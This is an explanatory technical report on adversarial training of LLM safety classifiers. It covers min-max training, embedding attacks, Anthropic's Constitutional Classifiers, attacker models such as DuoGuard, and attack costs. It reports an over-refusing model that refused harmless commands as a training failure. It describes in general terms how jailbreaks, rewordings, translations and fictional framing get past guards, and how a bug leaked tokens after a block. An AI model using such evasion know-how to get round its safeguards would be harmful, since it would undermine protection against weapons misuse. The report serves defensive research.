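# Adversarial training of safety classifiers: what it costs, where returns diminish, and whether it does more than raise the cost of attack

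## What a safety classifier is and what it means to raise the cost of attack

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for violations of a content policy, so that surrounding software can block high-scoring text. Companies that offer chatbots place these classifiers around the large language model (LLM) that writes the answers. Researchers also call them guardrail models, or guards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built some of the best-documented classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

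Most commercial LLMs already have some training to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. If the system also has a guard, a jailbreak must get past both the guard and the LLM's own training. *SoK*, a survey of guards by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), therefore counts an attack as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the LLM still produces harmful content. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry most about this kind because a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot check whether the answers are right, so a trick that works only once is of little use.

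Adversarial training is one way to make a safety classifier harder to fool. Developers train the classifier on correctly labeled inputs that were made or chosen because they fool it. Whether this can stop a determined attacker or only raises the cost of attack depends on what one measures.

### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks the user's prompt before the LLM answers. Blocking a prompt saves the operator the cost of generating an answer, but the classifier has only the prompt to go on. An output classifier checks the answer. Sharma and colleagues used both, and their output classifier gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). When the score crosses a set limit, the answer stops. Users can therefore read the text as it appears, but the operator can't take back what is already on the screen.

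A classifier's protection also depends on the software around it. In one test of Sharma and colleagues' system, a programming error caused an apparent universal jailbreak by releasing up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Some answers look harmless until you see the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the separate input and output models with an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with the input that led to it. The paper also uses linear probes, small classifiers that read the guarded LLM's internal activations while it writes. A probe adds almost no computation because the LLM produces those activations anyway.

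### From text to a score, and from a score to a decision

The guard is often a language model trained further on labelled examples. In a common design, its last layer produces a number $z$ of any size, and the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A $z$ of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a $z$ of 3 gives about 0.95. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it.

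The scores below are invented. Four of the texts are harmless and four are harmful.

| Text | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for bread | harmless | 0.01 | allowed | allowed |
| School question about acids | harmless | 0.12 | allowed | allowed |
| How to store pesticide safely | harmless | 0.38 | blocked | allowed |
| Essay on gas warfare in 1917 | harmless | 0.55 | blocked | allowed |
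| Weapon request, skilled jailbreak | harmful | 0.08 | allowed | allowed |
| Weapon request, crude jailbreak | harmful | 0.46 | blocked | allowed |
| Weapon request, reworded | harmful | 0.81 | blocked | blocked |
| Weapon request, plain | harmful | 0.97 | blocked | blocked |

At a threshold of 0.30, the guard misses a quarter of the harmful texts, and its false positive rate (the share of harmless texts it blocks) is 50%. At 0.70, the false positive rate falls to zero, but the guard misses half of the harmful texts. No threshold separates the two groups completely. To catch the skilled jailbreak, which scores 0.08, the operator would have to block everything except the bread recipe.

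Real operators work at much lower false positive rates, because nearly all of their traffic is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that rate, it would still refuse about a thousand of every million harmless requests. Instead of the false positive rate, papers often report the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly. The two rates are close when harmful requests are rare.

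A guard can do well on one side of this trade-off by doing badly on the other. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards and found that the LlamaGuard models handled 97–99% of harmless prompts correctly but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web post on research by Sharma and colleagues, reports that an early prototype had the opposite problem. Invited attackers found no universal jailbreak in it, but it refused too many harmless queries. A claim that a guard resists attack is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

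Adversarial training is meant to change the scores themselves, which moving the threshold does not do. In this example, the goal is to raise the skilled jailbreak's score from 0.08 to near 0.9 without also raising the score of the essay on gas warfare.

### Attackers, tests and the cost of an attack

How hard a guard is to fool depends on what the attacker can see. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can submit queries and see results but knows little or nothing else. Anyone who downloads an open guard has close to white-box access. A customer of a commercial chatbot has black-box access and often learns only that the system blocked a request.

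The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of target requests, on which the attack gets through. This rate depends heavily on who chose the attacks. In a static test, the evaluator runs a list of attacks fixed before the defence was built or without regard to it. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit it. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and says evaluators should use adaptive attacks.

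A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply when the test prompts change. The best guard in Young's study, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of prompts that Young had newly written. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the training data. There were only 145 new prompts, and they also differed in style, so the gap probably reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Both sets were fixed, and nobody was adjusting prompts to beat Qwen3Guard in particular.

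An attack can also be easy to carry out even when its success rate is low. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker has about a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 tries, which a script could make in minutes. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why researchers also measure attack cost, which is the expert hours, queries, compute or money needed to find a working attack. Cunningham and colleagues count serious vulnerabilities per thousand attacker queries and record the hours each discovery took.

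The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. This took an expert 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later, a difference of about 40 times. The comparison covers whole systems with all their safeguards, so it does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The 10-minute figure also leaves out the work someone else did to find the weakness, which was already public, while the 7-hour figure includes the time the testers needed to develop a new attack. Reusing a known weakness can take far less work than finding it, so the first attacker's effort is a poor guide to the hundredth's unless the developer fixes the weakness in between.

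### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training has an exact mathematical form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated in a form equivalent to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W_{\theta}(x,y)\,\big], \qquad W_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

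Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of examples they come from, and $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ is large when the classifier gets an example badly wrong and near zero when it is confidently right.

An attacker chooses a change $\delta$ from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes and adds it to the input $x$ to make the loss as large as possible. $W_{\theta}(x,y)$ is the resulting worst-case loss, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over all examples. The developer looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the same problem without the inner maximum.

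If the developer gets the average worst-case loss down to nearly zero, no allowed change will fool the classifier, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. This guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and it requires the developer to find the worst change during training. For small images, Mądry and colleagues had evidence that a standard search comes close to finding it. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

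Adversarial training was developed in image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found a fast way to compute small changes that make a network misclassify a picture, which made it practical to train on the altered pictures. On images of handwritten digits, this training cut their network's error on altered pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later trained against a stronger attack, which searches for harmful changes in many steps. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits, but only 46% of the pictures in CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

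For images, an allowed change is usually defined as one that moves each pixel by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$. A person still sees the same object, so the correct label doesn't change. Pixel values also vary almost continuously, so a search can follow the slope of the loss towards an image the classifier handles worse. Text is harder because, as NIST notes, it is discrete and an altered text has to keep its meaning. Inserting the word "not" may reverse the meaning of a request, while translating the request into Finnish changes every word but leaves the meaning the same. The number of altered characters is therefore a poor guide to whether the label should change.

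In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out a deeper mismatch between research on defences and real attacks, before chatbots were common. They ranked what an attacker may do, from changes that no human could notice, through changes that preserve the content, to any input at all. Much of the research assumed that attackers could make only unnoticeable changes, but real attackers seldom face that limit. For example, people who stream a pirated boxing match will crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers do not mind.

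A jailbreaker is near the least constrained end of the scale. The prompt doesn't have to resemble an earlier prompt or look natural, as long as it gets a usable answer from the LLM. For text, $\mathcal{S}$ would therefore have to be something like "every text that gets the same forbidden help", which nobody can list. The size of that set depends partly on the guarded LLM. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not.

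In practice, developers train on attacks that people or programs have come up with, and on variations of them. The inner maximum becomes the worst case among the attacks found so far, so the guarantee no longer extends to attacks outside that set. How much protection remains has to be measured by experiment.

### Three possible answers

Let $C_0$ be the cost of finding a working attack on a guard without adversarial training, and $C_1$ the cost for the same guard with it. For a fair comparison, the attackers, the LLM behind the guard and the false positive rate should be the same, and the attackers should be free to try any attack.

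One possibility is that the training makes attacks infeasible in practice, so that $C_1$ exceeds any realistic attacker's budget. Evidence for this would be that skilled, adaptive attackers keep failing even with many times more time and money. That evidence can never be conclusive, because a failed search gives only a lower limit on $C_1$, and NIST notes that widely used machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers rely on. A single universal jailbreak found within a realistic attacker's budget would refute the claim for that version of the guard.

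The training may instead raise the cost by a lasting multiple. Attackers still get through, but the ratio $C_1/C_0$ stays well above one even after they have had time to study the guard and exchange notes. This could be valuable. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", a period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious users can easily access it, in which governments and companies can prepare. But a multiple large enough to deter a casual attacker may not deter a funded group.

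The least favourable answer is displacement, where the guard learns to block the attacks in its training data and attackers switch to other inputs with little extra effort. When this happens, the attack success rate on a static test falls steeply, but adaptive attackers need about as many hours or queries as before. Displacement is easy to mistake for real progress because static tests take much less effort to run than adaptive ones.

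The order of moves also matters. As Gilmer and colleagues observe, if an attacker commits to a procedure that ignores the defender's model, the defender can collect samples of its output and train on them. If the attacker instead responds to the model, the defender has no stable target. A fixed defence, one that does not change while attackers study it, always gives the attacker the last move. A developer who retrains after each discovery temporarily regains that move, so the ratio could be poor for any single version of a guard but still reasonable for one that is constantly updated.

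In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge in which 339 people tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The company left its classifiers unchanged for a week. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, so a test that ended then might have suggested that attack was closed off. In the last two days, four participants succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak, after roughly 3,700 hours of effort by the whole group. An automatic grader told participants how well each attempt had done, which is help a real attacker would lack. The result rules out closure for that version of the guard, at least under those conditions. Because the same people never faced a guard without adversarial training, $C_0$ is unknown, and the result cannot distinguish a lasting multiple from displacement.

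## How adversarial examples are made and used in training

The hardest part of the min-max formula is the inner maximum, the search for the change that fools the classifier most, and methods differ in how they search. A developer can search among the numbers that represent the text inside the classifier, have a language model write new text from rules, pay people to find failures, or train a second model to attack the classifier. Searching among the numbers follows the formula most closely, but it finds changes that no user could type.

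### Small changes to embeddings

Before processing a text, an LLM or a guard built from one replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (often thousands) that represents the token. An exact search over real text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token endings for a single prompt. Even approximate searches are slow, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) says the computation they require is what limits adversarial training on real jailbreak prompts. Embeddings vary continuously, so a program can follow the slope of the loss, as it can with the pixels of an image.

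Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a small list of numbers $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$. The set of allowed changes is

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)\;:\;\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i\}$$

where $\|\delta_i\|_2$ is the length of the change and $\varepsilon$ is its limit. They trained chat models rather than guards. Each training example contains a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a safe answer, which is always the same one-line refusal. In outline, their main algorithm, CAT, works like this:

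```text
for each batch of training examples:

    # Inner loop: search for the most damaging change d
    choose a starting value for d
    repeat 10 times:
        g = slope of log P(harmful answer | embeddings + d) in d
        d = d + step_size * sign(g)
        shorten any d_i that is longer than epsilon

    # Outer loop: adjust the weights while d stays fixed
    loss = - log P(safe answer    | embeddings + d)
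           + log P(harmful answer | embeddings + d)
           - log P(normal answer  | ordinary request)
    move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers loss
```

The first two terms of the loss make the model more likely to refuse and less likely to give the harmful answer while it is under attack. The third keeps the model useful. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier built R2D2, a similar algorithm that trains on real adversarial text, and found that without such a term their model learned to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues also cap the first two terms so that training doesn't keep optimizing on examples the model already handles.

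CAT's inner loop differs slightly from the formula of Mądry and colleagues. It searches for the change that makes one particular harmful answer most likely, while the formula uses the change that makes the correct answer least likely. In a chat model these can be different changes, because there are countless other answers. In a guard with two labels they are the same, because raising the probability of "harmless" lowers the probability of "harmful" by an equal amount. A developer could therefore follow the original formula exactly by running these loops on a guard with its usual classification loss.

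It isn't obvious that this should help against real text. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 5–10% of the average length of an embedding. The embeddings of two different tokens are usually much further apart than that, so swapping one token for another usually takes the input outside $\mathcal{S}$. Even a perfect solution to the inner problem would therefore guarantee almost nothing about the text an attacker can send.

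In their experiments, some protection carried over to three automated attacks that write real text, which they tested on 40 harmful requests. PAIR, which rewords whole prompts, succeeded on 16 requests (40%) against a model trained with R2D2 and on 4 (10%) against a comparable model trained with CAT. A variant called CAPO, which penalises drift from the original model instead of training on ordinary requests, produced one model that withstood all three attacks on all 40 requests, though zero successes in 40 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Robustness did not improve when they ran CAPO without the inner loop, so the gain came from the attacks in that loop and not from the extra training.

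They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a comparison of only four models.

A plausible explanation is that both kinds of attack work by moving the model's internal activations towards the harmful answer. Small changes to every token can add up to a large shift several layers in, and a model that has learned to resist the shift may resist it whatever the cause. Some theoretical work supports this kind of wider protection. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Fu and others in which training on adversarial endings of one length protects against endings quadratically longer, so doubling the length used in training would roughly quadruple the length covered.

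Protection seems to carry over less reliably to rewordings. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change particular tokens from attacks that rephrase the whole prompt. PAIR, a rephrasing attack, still succeeded often against two of the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAT.

A model can also learn to refuse requests based on the wrong feature of the training data. The harmful requests in the public training set are mostly commands, and the R2D2 model had learned to refuse commands. It would not respond to "Tell me a story", yet it answered some harmful requests phrased in a different grammatical style. Xhonneux and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless commands. The search over embeddings could not have corrected this, because a small change to the embeddings of a command doesn't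 turn it into a question, so questions have to be added to the training data.

### Examples written from rules

Sharma and colleagues aimed for breadth when they built the data for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Language models wrote nearly all of it. The process starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that describe harmful and harmless kinds of content. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, the constitution lists topics such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals as harmful, and topics such as school chemistry and common medicines as harmless.

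A helpful-only model (an LLM not trained to refuse) writes queries for every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another LLM removes any refusals, because a refusal left among the harmful answers would teach the classifier to block refusals. The labels come from the rules, so nobody has to read each text to label it.

Software then creates variants of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it, changing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the LLM), applying known types of jailbreak, and combining these methods. If a variant preserves the original meaning, it keeps the original label. Combining five languages, ten styles and four system prompts would turn one query into 200 examples.

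Automated red-teaming adds attacks that are less mechanical. The developers prompt a helpful-only model with forbidden queries from the earlier steps and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, and ask it to write new attacks. For attacks that are long or spread over several messages, the model first writes a template, then fills it in over further calls.

This step turned out to be hard to do well. Sharma and colleagues used the data to train their early guards and found that it helped. They left it out of the later chemical-weapons guards because the examples labelled benign were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable. They advise checking that each generated attack really gets harmful content out of a helpful-only model, and keeping the benign examples away from the boundary. However, keeping them away excludes the harmless texts near the boundary,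 which a guard most needs to learn about.

Training on harmless examples made the guards more robust to attack. Besides ordinary prompts from outside contractors, Sharma and colleagues generated three groups of harmless examples: harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and requests that are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, such as making a fake ID. The last group counts as harmless here because the guard is meant to block only requests related to chemical weapons. Leaving out any of the three groups made the guards worse, and including all the generated harmless data improved robustness by over 40% compared with leaving it all out. The guard blocks text that scores above a threshold. If harmless chemistry questions score 0.6, the threshold has to be higher than that, and attacks that score 0.5 get through. Training on harmless examples lowers the scores of those questions,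 so the threshold can be lowered to block more attacks.

With the data in hand, the training itself involves no search for a worst case. The input guard learns to predict the next word after a template that describes the task, where the next word is the verdict. The output guard has a harder job, since it must score an unfinished answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens with label $y$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,\,p_t)$$

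Here $p_t$ is the estimated probability, after $t$ tokens, that the whole answer will be harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the loss for predicting the next token, weighted by $\lambda$, and it preserves the guard's general language ability. Every opening fragment has the same label as the complete answer, so the guard learns to recognise when an innocent first sentence is leading to a harmful answer.

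Because one high score stops the answer for good, the training gradually shifts from the current score to the highest score so far. If $s_t$ is the raw score at token $t$, then

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\,\max(s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the raw scores of three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. At the third token, $p_t$ is 0.2 when $\omega=0$, 0.45 when $\omega=0.5$ and 0.7 when $\omega=1$. Starting straight away with the maximum would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would then receive any correction.

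Sharma and colleagues also found that both guards did best when they started from a model without safety training. If a model has already learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, that behavior carries over and conflicts with a narrower rule about chemical weapons.

The pipeline can cover only the topics in the constitution and the techniques the developers know about, though in a great many combinations. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, the rewriting does not depend on which examples the current guard gets wrong.

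### Human rounds and one example followed through

People supply some of that missing direction. Testers attack the guard, reviewers label the inputs that fooled it, and the developer trains a new version. Cunningham and colleagues credit two groups with attacking various versions of their system: paid testers recruited with help from HackerOne, which runs such programmes, and outside teams from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI.

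A single tester may find only a handful of failures, which is very little data for a large model. When Sharma and colleagues noticed a weakness during development, they could adapt the constitution's rules or the rewriting and generate new examples without collecting them by hand. In preliminary experiments, they also reduced false positives by finding which harmless topics a guard blocked too often, adding those topics to the harmless rules, and retraining.

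This hypothetical round uses the guard from the earlier example, with its threshold of 0.70. A tester puts a request for weapon-production steps in a fictional scene. The guard scores the request 0.08 and lets it through.

1. A reviewer checks that the request really is harmful. An LLM without safeguards answers it with forbidden technical detail, so the label is "harmful". Had the LLM produced only a story, the guard would have been right and there would be nothing to fix.
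2. The reviewer writes a harmless twin. It has the same scene, length and tone, but the character explains how to store pesticide safely. The guard scores this 0.04.
3. Software makes several variants of both texts, in other wordings and languages. The developer keeps some of each for testing.
4. The developer adds the remaining variants to the old training data and trains the guard again.
5. The developer tests the new guard on the reserved variants, on older attacks and on ordinary traffic, and resets the threshold if the scores have moved.

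To see why the twin matters, compare what could happen with and without it.

| Text | Correct label | Before | Retrained without twin | Retrained with twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester's jailbreak | harmful | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Reserved variant of it | harmful | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Reserved variant of the twin | harmless | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Essay on gas warfare in 1917 | harmless | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
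| Same request, unrelated disguise | harmful | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Without the twin, the easiest way to raise the jailbreak's score is to treat the fictional scene itself as a sign of harm, and the guard starts to block innocent stories. The twin prevents this through its effect on the loss. For a text with score $s$ and label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the slope of the loss with respect to $z$, the number from which the score is computed, is $s-y$. At the start, the jailbreak pushes its own $z$ up with a strength of 0.92, while the twin pushes down with a strength of only 0.04 because the guard already scores it correctly. If training begins to penalise the scene, the twin's score rises and its push grows with it, reaching 0.74 when the score is 0.74. Both pushes fade only when the guard distinguishes the two texts by the requests they contain.

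In the last row, the same request in an unrelated disguise scores 0.12 and still gets through. Experiments are needed to show how far a real repair extends beyond the attack that prompted it. In early work, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on successful attacks to train away the harmful behaviour, but the improvement did not reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. That was one reason they turned to separate guards.

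### An attacker model trained against the guard

Human testers are slow, and several groups have replaced them with a language model that learns from the guard's mistakes. Reinforcement learning does this by giving the attacker a numerical reward for each attempt and making the better-rewarded kinds of output more likely. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) uses the reward

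$$r=\begin{cases}1-s_{\text{correct}} & \text{if the guard chooses the wrong label}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label. If the guard is wrong and gives the correct label a probability of 0.4, the attacker earns 0.6. If the guard is confidently wrong, at 0.1, the attacker earns 0.9. An attempt that nearly works earns nothing, which makes the early stages of learning harder when the guard is already good.

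*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to tune the generator of its training data, and uses a small language model to select hard examples for a larger one.

The most fully described system of this type is DuoGuard, by Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. Its guard is a small model with 0.5 billion weights, and its attacker is an 8-billion-weight LLM that does not refuse harmful requests. They start from about two million labelled texts, 81% of them in English. In each round:

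1. The attacker takes a labelled text and writes eight new versions in a chosen language. It gets one set of instructions for harmful texts and another for harmless ones, so that the versions keep the original label.
2. The guard classifies the new versions.
3. The versions it got wrong, harmful and harmless alike, join the training data. The rest do not.
4. The developers train the guard again from scratch on the enlarged data.
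5. They train the attacker on pairs of versions, one that fooled the guard and one that did not, so that the fooling kind becomes likelier.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs without computing a separate reward during training. In the invented example above, step 3 would leave out a generated harmless twin in the first round because the guard classified it correctly. The twin would enter the data only after the guard had begun to block it, so a guard trained this way may need an extra round to stop blocking harmless twins.

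After two rounds, the guard's average F1 score on six English test sets was 74.9, against 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, a guard sixteen times its size. (F1, scaled here from 0 to 100, combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of blocked texts that were actually harmful.) LlamaGuard3 did better on two of the six. The two guards also started from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the attacker's effect. The paper's round-by-round results isolate it better, and the large improvements in them were in French, Spanish and German. Only 13% of the first round's new examples were English. The attacker had mostly found languages in which the guard lacked practice. That is useful, but it is little evidence that the guard would resist a skilled adversary, especially since all six tests were static.

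A further weakness of training on misclassified texts is that the share with wrong labels grows as the guard improves. Suppose an attacker model writes 1,000 texts, and 30 of them have drifted in meaning so that their labels are wrong. A guard that judges 95% of texts correctly will make about 49 real errors on the other 970. It will also correctly judge about 29 of the 30 mislabelled texts, but these will be counted as errors. Of the 78 or so "failures" that go into training, 37% therefore have wrong labels. If the guard reaches 99% accuracy, real errors fall to about 10, the false ones stay near 30, and the mislabelled share rises to 75%. The attacker also gets its reward for these drifted texts, so it learns to write more of them.

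These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general and may partly explain the problems with Sharma and colleagues' automated red-teaming data. To limit the problem, Deng and colleagues filter their data and have a model judge its own output. Extra rounds will stop helping unless any filter's error rate falls along with the guard's.

### Which methods solve the min-max problem

Developers call all of these methods adversarial training, but the methods minimise different things. For example, a harmful request might have ten possible rewordings. The guard handles nine well, with a loss of 0.1 each, but fails badly on the tenth, with a loss of 3.0 (a score of about 0.05).

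Data augmentation draws rewordings from a fixed recipe and minimises the average loss, which is 0.39 in this example. That average is low, but an attacker who tries all ten rewordings will get through. Min-max training would instead minimise the worst loss, 3.0, by training on the tenth rewording until the guard caught it.

DuoGuard's theory falls between these two. Its attacker maximises the guard's loss but pays a penalty for moving away from the text it would have written before training. With $p$ for the attacker's distribution over texts, $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the original one, and $\beta$ for the size of the penalty, a standard identity gives the value of the attacker's best strategy:

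$$\max_{p}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[L]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\Big)=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{L/\beta}\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. If the original attacker is equally likely to write each of the ten rewordings, the resulting loss is 0.43 for $\beta=10$, close to the average. It is 1.10 for $\beta=1$ and 2.77 for $\beta=0.1$, which is close to the worst case. A text that the original attacker would never write has no influence at any $\beta$.

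Deng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the guard and the attacker reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing alone. The theorem covers only an attacker that is one regularised language model, so it doesn't support their broader claim that the guard then performs as well as it can against all possible harmful inputs. The proof also assumes that both sides find their ideal response in each round, whereas the working system draws eight samples per text and fits a neural network to the results.

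| Method | Inputs used in training | What selects them | How often selection responds to the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | altered embeddings, not text | slope of the loss | at every training step |
| Trained attacker | real text | the guard's errors on a few samples | once a round |
| Human rounds | real text | testers' skill and judgement | once a round |
| Rules and rewriting | real text | coverage of topics and styles | not by design |

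Xhonneux and colleagues distinguish adversarial training from data augmentation by whether training keeps adapting to worst-case attacks on the current model. By that standard, embedding search approximates the min-max problem well within the small set of changes it allows. The inner search may not need to be very thorough, since one large step gave about as much robustness as ten small ones in their tests. A trained attacker searches over real text but approximates the problem only roughly. Rounds of human testing select inputs that fool the guard, but nobody can say how close the testers came to the worst input. Anthropic's pipeline of rules and rewriting is data augmentation, apart from the repairs its developers made when testing exposed a weakness.

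Methods that are closer to the formula are not necessarily more protective. Embedding search handles its worst case thoroughly, but an ordinary user cannot submit that input. Augmentation gives no assurance about the worst case, but it can expose the guard to Finnish, fiction and computer code, which lie far outside any small region around an English command. R2D2 searched real text during training for one type of attack, and Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that this took 299 times as much computation as their own method. Dékány and colleagues try to get some of the benefits of both embedding search and real text by mixing a limited number of real-text attacks into embedding training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes the running time as comparable to that of embedding training alone.

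## What it costs in compute, labour and wrongly blocked requests

A developer pays once to train each version of a guard and again each time it checks a request. Testers also cost money, and users are worse off whenever the guard blocks a harmless request. Most of the published figures come from the companies and researchers who built the guards.

### Training compute

Training a neural network takes two kinds of computation. A forward pass runs an example through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass finds the slope of the loss. An ordinary training step uses one of each. An attack on the embeddings with $K$ steps adds $K$ more of each, because the program has to recompute the slope after every change. The cost of a training step therefore rises by a factor of about

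$$\frac{K\ \text{attack steps}+1\ \text{weight update}}{1\ \text{weight update}}=K+1$$

CAT uses ten attack steps, which multiplies training compute by 11. Xhonneux and colleagues put the increase in training time at about an order of magnitude. Their one-step version would reduce the multiplier to about 2, but with a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and general ability.

The exact factor depends on how much compute the weight update takes. CAPO uses 24 passes per example, 20 of them for the attack. The other four presumably process the safe and harmful answers, forwards and backwards, so the attack multiplied the number of passes by six. A guard learns only one label per text, so its weight update takes less compute and the factor should be closer to $K+1$.

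Searching over real text takes far more compute because the gradient gives only a rough idea of which tokens to replace, so the program has to run the network on many candidates to compare them. R2D2, which searches real text, needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for one adversarial example. That is 128.5 times as many passes in total as CAT, which needs 10 of each.

Measured times are consistent with this count. On one A100 graphics processor (GPU), a single weight update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT. R2D2's batches were four times as large, so it took roughly 120 times as long per example (about 6.1 seconds, compared with 0.05 for CAT).

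Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for R2D2 and 553,000 for CAPO, which gives their ratio of 299. R2D2 would have needed about 1.3 billion passes if it had computed a new attack for every example at every step, instead of reusing each attack for several training steps.

Embedding training is cheap by the standards of AI companies. The experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues together took at least 1,904 GPU-hours, which would cost about $3,800 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Their models had 2 to 7 billion weights, and they trained only a small set of added weights in each. Dékány and colleagues found that costs rose roughly in line with model size, so a model with 70 billion weights should cost about ten times as much to train as one with 7 billion. Their mixed method took less compute than CAT or R2D2, but slightly more than latent adversarial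 training, which attacks the activations in a model's hidden layers.

A developer can train a model with little compute and still need a lot to test whether the training worked, because real-text attacks take so much compute to run. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 harmful requests in their main tests for this reason. Dékány and colleagues also had to keep their samples small, and they name the resulting noise as a main limitation of their work.

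Anthropic's pipeline of rules and rewriting has no inner loop, so the $K+1$ rule does not apply. Its training compute depends on how many variants of each example the developers generate, and they also pay for the LLM calls used to write those variants.

### What the first Constitutional Classifiers cost to run

Running costs matter more for a busy service because they grow with every request. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their classifiers for chemical weapons added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They based the estimate on token prices instead of measuring the computation directly. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. The input classifier reads the prompt and the output classifier reads the answer, so the added share is approximately

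$$\text{overhead}=\frac{(N+M)\,c}{N\,p_{\text{in}}+M\,p_{\text{out}}}$$

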